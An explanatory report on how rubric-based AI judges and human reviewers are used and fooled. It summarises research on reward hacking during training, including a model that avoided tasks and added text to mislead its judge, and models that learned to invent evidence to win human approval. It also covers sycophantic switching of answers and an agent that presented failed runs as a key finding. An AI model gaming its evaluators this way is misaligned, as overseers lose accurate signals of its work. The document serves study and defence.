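*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues at Meta, September 2026) reports a less obvious failure. The researchers removed one section, such as the introduction, from a good computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement of similar length. Judges then compared the replacement with the original in both orders. They preferred the AI-written section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which models wrote and judged. When the judges used a rubric written by GPT-5.6, they preferred the AI-written section every time.

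The rubrics were part of the problem because they tended to list every claim, method and result that a section might mention. This favoured a replacement that summarised the whole paper, while the human authors lost points for details they had left out on purpose.

Li and colleagues fixed this by changing the instructions for writing rubrics. They gave a model the current instructions and the cases where the AI-written section had scored higher, and the model proposed a revision that would favour the expert's section for its real quality. After several rounds, the experts' average score on papers held back for validation rose from 3.4 to 5.0, and the AI's fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded selecting material, writing concisely and keeping to the section's purpose. This first test used only eight papers for revision and five for validation.

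The researchers then trained a model on rubrics of this kind and compared its writing blind with the untrained version's. They preferred the trained model's paper sections by 16 to 2 and its story continuations by 19 to 1. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) contrasts these 38 judgements with a claim by Jason Weston, one of the researchers, that the team had "solved the AI slop problem". The results suggest a real improvement, but the researchers were the judges, and neither comparison included the experts' originals. On Wikipedia articles, training raised the model's rubric score only from 2.7 to 4.0, on a scale where human writing scores 10. Li and colleagues partly blame a weak judge for this.

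The method also assumes that the expert's version is better, which is reasonable for well-chosen papers, but a preference for AI writing is not always a mistake. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors and an AI judge usually preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished research to reviews by well-paid experts. If a team revises a rubric until human work wins, it may train the judge to detect human habits instead of quality. Before using the method for strategy memos, a company should have experienced readers compare its best memos with AI-written ones, without telling them which is which. It should then revise the rubric only on pairs where they prefer the human memo.

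## What happens when a model is trained against a judge

Suppose a company tests its judge on 200 memos that experienced reviewers have marked, and the judge agrees with them on nine criteria out of ten. The company then trains a model to write memos, using the judge's scores as the reward. Training reinforces the memos that score well, including those the judge scored too generously. After a few hundred training steps, a mistake that affected two of the test memos may affect most of what the model writes, as happened with the rewarded words in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments.

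### Wrong credits under a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer medical or science questions, each with its own weighted rubric. The reward came from GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak judge, in one pair of runs and from GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs more to run, in the other. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) used the same rubrics to grade the model's answers to 300 test questions. The panel's grades did not affect training.

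If the training judge's score rises, the answers may be better, or the model may have found the judge's weaknesses, or both. To separate these, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at new credits, meaning criteria that the training judge had rejected 25 steps earlier and now accepted. Their exploitation rate is the weighted share of new credits that all three panel members reject:

exploitation rate = Σ w·n·x / Σ w·n

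The sums cover every criterion of every test question. Here w is the criterion's weight, n is 1 if the credit is new and 0 otherwise, and x is 1 if the whole panel rejects that credit and 0 otherwise. If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects four of those credits, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Questions | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
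|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medical | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Training with the weak medical judge improved the answers at first, raising the panel's score from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250. The panel's score then levelled off and slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. Larger models had the same problem. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

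The rise is better evidence of gaming than the level, because a judge that errs at random also gives some undeserved new credits. Scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, support the same conclusion. The model trained with the weak medical judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

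The panel can be wrong too. In a separate test against medical and science experts, its members had F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B's 80. Some of the credits that the strong judge gave and the panel rejected may therefore have been deserved. But the exploitation rate counts only unanimous rejections, so it misses any wrong credit that even one panel member accepts.

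The study's figures for false positives and false negatives also can't be used directly to calculate Youden's J. On medical criteria, GPT-4o-mini had 10.3% false positives and 6.8% false negatives. Together with the 82.9% agreement, these add up to 100%, so they are shares of all verdicts, whereas J needs error rates calculated separately for bad and good work. Using the figures as they are would give a J of 0.83. If the answers actually met 30% of the criteria, for example, the false positive rate would be 10.3/70, or 15%, the false negative rate would be 6.8/30, or 23%, and J would be only about 0.63.

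### Mistakes that judges keep making

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs and used language models to describe and sort them. Nearly all fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partly met criteria (36.0%).** The judge credits a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only some. A memo that estimates the loss from a fall in the currency gets credit for "estimates the currency risk and explains how to limit it".
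- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The judge infers something that the answer never states. A memo that recommends a local partner gets credit for explaining why the company needs one.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The judge accepts something on the right topic that isn't what the criterion requires. A paragraph about trade policy gets credit for stating the import tariff.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both. The mix also hardly changed during training, so the model was producing more of the same errors rather than finding new kinds. A rubric's author can target these errors by splitting compound criteria and requiring the judge to quote the passage that earns each credit, though the study did not test either remedy.

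### When the rubric leaves out what matters

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward worse work if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The three panel models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they judged by the rubric, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when they judged without it.

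The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities without using the rubric. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91, relevance by 1.10, factual correctness by 0.85 and overall quality by 1.02. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The rubrics' weights may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Suppose a memo's rubric has nine criteria for topics to cover and one for making no false statements, all equally weighted. A writer who adds three missing topics but makes false statements about two of them gains three points and loses at most one. A better judge will detect the false statements more reliably, but the rubric's weights will stay the same.

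The strong judge helped somewhat. On medical questions, overall quality fell less than half as much as it did under the weak judge. The strong judge did best on science questions, but even there the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons with the original model when the judges had no rubric.

However, the judges without a rubric also had criteria. Their instructions were to rate conciseness and correctness, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Those instructions penalised the faults that the rubrics mostly ignored. The experiment therefore shows that two reasonable standards disagreed sharply, but not that doctors or patients would prefer the original answers. On HealthBench, where 22.5% of the rubric weight concerns things to avoid, overall quality fell by only 0.24 points. That is consistent with the explanation based on weights, but the study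 did not vary the weights to test it.

### How soon a model finds a bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows all of the judge's biases or when the model starts to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore deliberately added known biases in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. An ordinary judge scored each answer, and a second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained one chosen feature. They trained a four-billion-parameter model with each of four features on two tasks, and it learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps.

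| Rewarded feature | Task | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Step at which gaming began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A set format | Following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

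The odds ratio compares the odds of finding the feature in successful answers with the odds in unsuccessful ones. Features that were less common in successful answers generally took longer to spread, probably because training reinforces whatever accompanies good answers. If well-argued memos also tend to have headings, a judge that gives extra credit for headings is likely to cause problems early in training. However, six runs with one small model are weak evidence for a general rule.

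The model never exploited the blessing bonus on instruction-following tasks or the format bonus on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suspect that it needed more training, so a few hundred steps without exploitation do not show that a judge has no exploitable biases.

Once gaming began, it usually spread quickly, except for the set format. The model was also worse at producing that format on request, succeeding 66% of the time compared with at least 95% for the other features. Training with the ordinary judge raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

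### Judges that reason before they score

A reasoning judge writes out an analysis before giving its score, which usually makes it more accurate. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model against one also gives better results. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the final judge and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. Some gave a score directly, while others first learned to reproduce the final judge's reasoning.

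On a fixed set of answers, a direct judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the final judge slightly better than a reasoning judge with four billion did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement), so the direct judge looked like the better choice. But every model trained with a direct judge ended up gaming it. The model's scores from the training judge rose towards the maximum while its scores from the final judge fell. Larger direct judges only delayed this. A rubric raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement to 89.7, but models still gamed it. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar reversal, in which a checklist-based judge was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better models.

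With the reasoning judges, the final judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then fast. But when the researchers inspected 100 outputs from one high-scoring model, they found that it had consistently avoided the task and added text that misled the judge about what the task required and how good the response was. Rewriting the final judge's instructions to warn about this pattern did not help.

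The same model also scored well on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, and a different scoring method. GPT-4.1 preferred its creative writing to a baseline model's in 89.6% of comparisons, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5, a much stronger model. Both judges it fooled come from OpenAI, and the training judge had learned from one of them, so the three may well share weaknesses. Newer judges may also resist this exploit. But a team that relied on the final judge's rising scores would have had no warning of the exploit.

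### Learning a hidden judge from its scores

A writer can learn a judge's preferences without any training of this kind. Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, a June 2026 report from the research company Fulcrum, gave AI agents the task of writing instructions for a model that composes poems. A judge scored the poems against a hidden rubric. The agent saw only the scores, could request a limited number of them, and finally submitted one set of instructions for testing on new topics. The researchers normalised the result as

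(S − blind) / (visible − blind)

where S is the final average score, "blind" is the average without any guidance, and "visible" is the average when the instructions come from someone who can see the rubric.

Across five judges, agents generally did better when they could request more scores. In one run with a limit of 1,000 scores, an agent using Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 91% of the gap on the hardest judge. It first compared broad styles, then looked for features that high-scoring poems shared, combined the promising ones and tested removing them. It needed fewer than 500 scored poems. Its first batch averaged 3.3, and poems written with its final instructions averaged 6.19 on new topics.

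In this test, the hidden rubric was the goal, so learning it was not gaming. But the same method would work on a judge whose preferences differ from what its owner wants. A company that hides its rubric from a memo writer gains little protection if the writer can submit hundreds of drafts and see a score for each. The poetry rubrics were easier to learn because they gave partial credit for each feature. Coarser verdicts should reveal less, but they would also give an honest writer less help.

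### Signs that training has gone wrong

When a model is trained against one judge, that judge's scores can keep rising after a stronger judge's scores start to fall. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions every 20 steps. Sonnet cost at least 20 times as much per token, which made it impractical to use for every training verdict. On medical questions, the score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising and reached 72%. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell about 22 points from its peak.

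Divergence between the two curves is stronger evidence of gaming than a constant gap. A second judge that is always too strict by the same amount has a lower curve, but that strictness cannot make its curve fall while the other rises. A judge that becomes stricter as the model's style changes could cause such a fall. A second judge with the same weaknesses as the first may also miss the gaming, as the reasoning-judge experiments showed, so it is worth having people read some of the highest-scoring outputs even when the curves do not diverge.

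Mahmoud and colleagues propose a sign that needs no second judge, the self-internalisation gap. At each checkpoint, the model writes answers with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the same model would find those answers without the rubric:

gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)]

The gap uses logarithms averaged per token. It is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as what the model writes without seeing the rubric becomes more like what it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end of the run.

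Calculating the gap requires access to the model's probabilities, and because the gap is based on the same rubric, it cannot show what the rubric omits. Its benefit in the study was also modest. In weak-judge medical runs with three sizes of model, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, while stopping at the training judge's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The study's result for the untrained model may matter more to a team deciding whether to train at all. When that model could see the rubric, it scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions, more than any trained model scored without seeing it. Many of those rubrics list the facts an answer should contain, so a more general rubric would probably help less.

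A team can also search its training logs for signs of gaming. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that saw only the tasks, rubrics, answers and scores. It detected gaming in all six runs, and its estimate of when the gaming began was 20 steps from the reference point on average. Simpler monitors that examined one step at a time missed three of the runs. Because all six runs contained gaming, they can't be used to estimate how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

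The simplest response to any of these signs is to stop training and return to the best earlier version of the model. In Yang and colleagues' science run, this would have kept a score of about 67% instead of the 46% at step 600. Stopping prevents further damage but doesn't improve the judge.

### Making the reward harder to exploit

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested defences against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models. One of the simplest defences, Yang and colleagues' rubric dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every attempt at a question. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. On science questions, ignoring half the criteria left Sonnet's score near 53% at step 600, compared with 46% without dropout. The score had still fallen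 more than 16 points from its peak, so stopping early would have helped much more. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them independently. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's attempts worked worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

Another response is to add negative criteria, which take points away for specific faults. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes a system called DR Tulu that writes new negative rules as exploits appear during training. Negative rules directly address the imbalance Mahmoud and colleagues found, though they left testing them to future work. A new rule covers only exploits that somebody has noticed, and a rule against false statements works only if the judge can recognise them. The survey also describes combining the rubric's score with the result of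 running the model's code, so that superficial compliance earns nothing. Teams can also mix verdicts from a trusted check into the training reward, though this takes more resources.

A team can look for omissions in a rubric before training starts. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write a bad answer that meets every criterion and another to confirm that the answer has a serious fault. A third model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model confirms that the valid criteria remain. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds. In one example, the rubric checked that an answer named Paris as the capital of France but did not penalize its claim that Paris is in Asia.

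Rubrics revised this way picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question. Accuracy was 72.8% when the sample answers weren't designed to fool the rubric, so the deliberate attacks seem to matter. Training with the revised rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings. The rubrics may still be open to gaming, because models wrote the attacks and confirmed the faults, and a fault that none of them recognises will remain in the rubric.

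## Using human reviewers as the standard

Someone who has taken companies into foreign markets may easily see a fault that no model detects. The earlier error-rate calculations relied on verdicts from such people, and any mistake in those verdicts carries over into every check that a team measures against them. The team therefore has to design the human review as carefully as the checks.

### Setting up the review

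Good reviewers know the subject, have no stake in the result and understand what the eventual reader needs. A team can test reviewers on a few memos with planted mistakes, such as a market estimate that counts the same customers twice. For *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program, trained them on warm-up examples and checked their error rates. Readers had three minutes for each judgement and, to encourage accuracy, were paid $3 for a correct one and $1.50 for an incorrect one.

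Reviewers should not know who or what produced the work. The team should remove names and put every memo into the same template, since a familiar layout can identify its author. Reviewers may still recognize a machine-written memo by its style, so it helps to ask them at the end which memos they think a machine wrote. If they guess much better than chance, they were not really blind.

A reviewer's standard can also shift during a session. In *Eight reports, one bar*, Schipper (2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, seven in one evening and the eighth the next day. A script showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three quarters of a level. Giving each reviewer the memos in a different random order stops this drift from always favouring the same ones.

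Comparing two memos side by side avoids most of the problem, because the reviewer applies the same standard to both. However, people have position biases, just as model judges do. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. The team should therefore vary which memo comes first.

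Reviewers can usefully compare an AI's work with a professional's version of the same task. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, and human evaluators decide whether the AI's result is at least as good as the one a paid professional delivered. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects when the index began and that Anthropic's Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. On GDPval, OpenAI's collection of professional tasks, graders in September 2025 rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than a human's in 47.6% of cases, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). These percentages depend on the choice of tasks and on how good the professional's version is. The better of two memos may still not be good enough to use, so reviewers should also answer a separate yes-or-no question,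 such as whether they would send the memo to the finance director.

Reviewers should give reasons, but the reasons they write after a verdict may not explain it. Wu asked 50 online participants to choose the better of two AI answers and then justify the choice. On a fifth of the trials, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and many praised features of the answer they had rejected. They were reading unfamiliar text and probably cared little about it, so an experienced strategist might notice more swaps. Either way, reasons are more useful if the reviewer names the criteria before choosing and quotes the passage behind each objection so that a colleague can check it.

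Finally, each reviewer should judge some memos twice, with enough time between to forget the first verdict. Suppose a reviewer gives the same verdict both times on 85% of these memos. If the reviewer makes random errors that are equally likely on every memo, each verdict matches their settled opinion about 92% of the time, because 0.92² + 0.08² ≈ 0.85. Even a check that always matched that settled opinion would then disagree with about 8% of the reviewer's verdicts.

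If three reviewers each read 60 memos and reread ten of them, at half an hour per reading, the review takes 105 hours. At $100 an hour, a standard based on 60 memos costs $10,500.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Raw agreement between reviewers can look better than it is. If two people each pass 80% of memos, they will often agree even if one of them decides by rolling dice. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

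κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of memos on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each passes a memo. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose each of two reviewers passes 80 of 100 memos, and they give the same verdict on 74. By chance, both would pass 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the memos and both would fail 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 68%. Kappa is (0.74 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.19.

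This is so low because the reviewers rarely failed the same memos. To produce these totals, both reviewers must have passed 67 memos and both failed 7, while each failed 13 that the other passed. They agreed on only 7 of the 33 memos that at least one of them failed, which would give a team little evidence of what a bad memo looks like.

Kappa has to be read together with the pass rate. If the reviewers had each passed half of the memos and still agreed on 74%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.48. Kappa is also imprecise in small samples. With 100 memos, a measured kappa of 0.19 is compatible with a true value from about −0.1 to 0.5. For scores on a scale, a weighted version of kappa counts small disagreements as less serious than large ones.

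Low kappa values are common even among experts. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two separate committees judge the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions and that a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Those figures imply an acceptance rate of about 25%, which would put chance agreement at 62.5% and kappa at about 0.33.

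### Three reasons reviewers disagree

Reviewers may disagree because one was careless, because one lacks the necessary knowledge, or because they want different things. Kappa doesn't distinguish between these causes, but they need different remedies.

| Source of disagreement | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The reviewer contradicts their own earlier verdicts and misses obvious planted mistakes | Shorten the sessions, pay for accuracy, collect more readings |
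| Missing expertise | The reviewer is consistent but misses mistakes that a specialist catches | Recruit a specialist for that criterion or supply the missing facts |
| Different tastes | Both reviewers are consistent, catch the planted mistakes and still disagree after comparing reasons | Record the verdicts separately for each audience |

More readings reduce errors from carelessness because random slips tend to cancel out. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time. The extra readings are most valuable when the two options are close in quality. In another of Wu's experiments, reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in quality, as measured by a reward model, nearly destroyed the signal in a new reward model's training data, while reversing them on the 30% with the largest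 difference left it largely intact.

A majority vote can overrule the only reviewer with the relevant expertise. Suppose a memo overlooks an import tariff that would wipe out the profit. Two generalists pass it and the one reviewer who knows Brazilian trade law rejects it, so the memo passes. A better method is to let the specialist decide the tariff question and the others judge what they know about.

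Reviewers can find out which kind of disagreement they have by discussing the memos they disagree on, but only after everyone has recorded a verdict. Someone who says "I missed that table" was careless, and someone who says "I didn't know about the tariff" lacked a fact. If two reviewers understand each other's reasons and neither changes their mind, they probably differ in taste. The team should keep the original verdicts, because reviewers may defer to a more senior or confident colleague during the discussion.

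Differences of taste are too common to treat as noise. Wu cites research that found disagreement with systematic causes in more than 30% of the examples in preference data. Preference training usually uses one verdict per pair, as if it didn't matter who gave it.

### Averaging and audiences

When tastes differ, averaging reviewers' scores can select work that nobody likes best. Suppose a shop asks new visitors and regular customers to score three page designs out of ten. New visitors give design A a 9 and regular customers give it a 3. Design B gets the reverse, and design C gets 6.5 from both groups. If the groups are the same size, A and B each average 6, so C wins with 6.5.

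If the shop can have only one page, C may well be the right choice, since neither group dislikes it. But if it can show each group a different page, showing A to one and B to the other would earn a 9 from everybody. The average also depends on who is on the panel. If 80% of the reviewers were new visitors, A would average 7.8 and win. A team that recruits whoever is available is therefore unintentionally choosing which visitors' preferences count most.

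A check should represent one audience when the work has a known reader or when the team can make a version for each group. The market-entry memo has to convince the finance director, so other people's preferences about its tone matter only if they help predict the director's reaction. When every group has to use the same version, as with a public form, the team can report each group's score and require each one to meet a minimum.

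Judgments of fact, such as whether a memo's budget is realistic, should not vary by audience, but readers may legitimately differ on whether the memo should open with the risks or the opportunity. A rubric that separates these two kinds of criteria lets a team use specialists to judge the factual ones and members of the audience to judge the others.

### What experts make of recent AI work

Careful human review can reveal faults that automatic benchmarks miss. The research group Epoch AI tested this on its own work. In its October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and research planning (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the context a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt per task without human help.

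The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that meeting 65% still means failing the task, because a manager would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easier ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of the tested models' output that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. A report with this flaw could have a clear structure and correct arithmetic and still be worthless. However, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

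*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), which Epoch published in November, reports hand-graded results for newer models. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of automatic benchmarks. A top score on the index therefore did not mean that a model's work was good enough for Epoch to use.

Kirgis and colleagues used even more specialised reviewers. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had researchers who had written those papers grade the results as conference submissions. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differs from the data a model usually handles. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing power for experiments.

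The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewers liked the literature surveys and some minor findings, but objected mainly to the agents' judgement. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap". Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures.

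These reviewers had spent months on the questions, so they were unusually well placed to spot a weak argument. But they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both biases. They chose this design partly because reviewers in ordinary blind review often lack the right expertise, and because a developer can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. Their approach is hard to scale. Each review took days of an expert's time, and the study covered only two papers.

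### When work is optimised for approval

Human reviewers become less reliable when a model learns from their approval. Wen and colleagues showed this in 2024 with two small language models. They trained one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, using rewards based on human judgements. They trained the other to write programs and rewarded it for passing two simple tests like those human reviewers tended to write.

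People approved the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but its correctness hardly improved. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that readers accepted as correct rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. For programs, the false positive rate rose by 18.3 points. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote less readable code and made fewer of the common errors that reviewers look for.

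The reviewers had only three minutes per answer and ten per program, and both models are weak by current standards, so the exact figures should not be applied to a modern system with careful reviewers. The method for finding the correct answers to the reading questions is more instructive. Three to five people answered each question with no time limit and without seeing a persuasive argument for a particular choice. A reviewer of a strategy memo can do something similar by looking at the market data and writing down which country seems better before reading the recommendation.

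Later research has focused on sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises an analysis in which human evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. A company that trains a memo-writing model on its director's approval could similarly get memos that recommend whatever the director already favoured. Using reviewers who don't know the director's preference partly guards against this.

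### Help for reviewers

AI can help reviewers examine work that would otherwise take too long. The simplest form of help is a critique, in which a model lists possible faults for the reviewer to check. In OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), model critics found more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

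On research papers, AI critics seem better at finding faults than at weighing them. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study could ask for AI reviews of their drafts. These reviews included many of the faults that human experts later considered decisive, but also many minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They also put too much trust in the most lenient reviewing tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. A human reviewer could have made better use of the same list by picking out the two or three objections that would justify rejecting the paper.

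The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, but this does not show that it was accurate, because both papers were bad and a tool that rejected everything would have done equally well. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) also used AI reviewers, which rated agent-written papers favourable or borderline for a specialist workshop. Nobody compared those ratings with human decisions, so the higher ratings may reflect better papers or more lenient reviewers.

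In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model decides who is right. The hope is that a false claim is harder to defend when an equally able opponent is looking for flaws. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about stories that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, and 60% when they saw only the question and possible answers.

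An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave people written arguments for a right and a wrong answer. The arguments did not make them more accurate, but relevant extracts from the text did. Evidence that the judge can verify may therefore matter more than the arguments. For a market-entry memo, a debate could expose a misquoted source or a double-counted market. It would help less with a forecast of what customers in Brazil will do, because the judge has no passage to check it against.

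Prover-verifier games are meant to make a model's work easier to check. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell right ones from wrong ones. In some rounds the prover is trained to write correct solutions that the verifier will accept, and in others to write wrong solutions that the verifier will accept. OpenAI researchers used this method on school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful solutions but less accurate at checking the deceptive ones. Training the verifier also requires known answers, which strategy memos don't have.

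An assistant may also simply agree with the reviewer. Wu asked 15 models which of two answers was better, then explicitly pressed them to change their answers. Among the 13 models with a clean test, the median rate at which they switched was 91.4%. A reviewer who writes "I think the budget looks fine, do you agree?" should expect little disagreement. A safer approach is for reviewers to write down their own verdict first, ask the model for specific objections without revealing that verdict, and check each objection against the memo. The team can also test whether the assistant leads reviewers to catch more real faults or only to report more imaginary ones, by having them review some memos with planted mistakes and some without, using the assistant for half of them.

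## Testing against real-world outcomes

A charity can compare a new appeal letter with its old one by asking reviewers, or by mailing both and counting the donations. Donations are closer to what the charity wants, but a badly designed test can easily mislead.

### Designing the test

The charity should choose the outcome it will measure, such as the share of recipients who donate within 60 days, before it posts any letters. If it instead checks 20 outcomes afterwards, it should expect about one to show a significant difference at the usual 5% level even if the letters work equally well.

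A real-world test also needs a comparison group. This year's donations may exceed last year's because an earthquake was in the news, so the old and new letters should go out in the same week. Staff who choose the recipients may send the new letter to their most loyal donors. Random assignment prevents this and, with enough people, makes the two groups similar even in ways nobody has measured. Online companies call such an experiment an A/B test. Where random assignment is impossible, a team can compare groups that seem similar, but an unnoticed difference between them could explain the result.

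Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measures they targeted. They also recommend A/A tests, in which both groups see the same version. About 5% of these tests should show a significant difference, and a much higher rate means something is wrong with the testing system. They warn against reading much into the first few days, when the running total of an effect is noisy. As it settles, the people who built a feature can easily mistake the change for users growing to like it. The charity should therefore fix the length of its test in advance and allow enough time for slow donors to reply.

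### How many people a test needs

Suppose 2.0% of recipients respond to the old letter, and the charity would switch to the new one if it raised the rate to 2.2%. It wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size if it is real, at the 5% significance level. The number of people in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two response rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.020 and 0.022, n is about 80,600, so the charity has to post more than 161,000 letters. Because the difference is squared, small effects are very expensive to detect. A rise to 3.0% would need only about 3,800 people per group, but a rise to 2.1% would need about 315,000.

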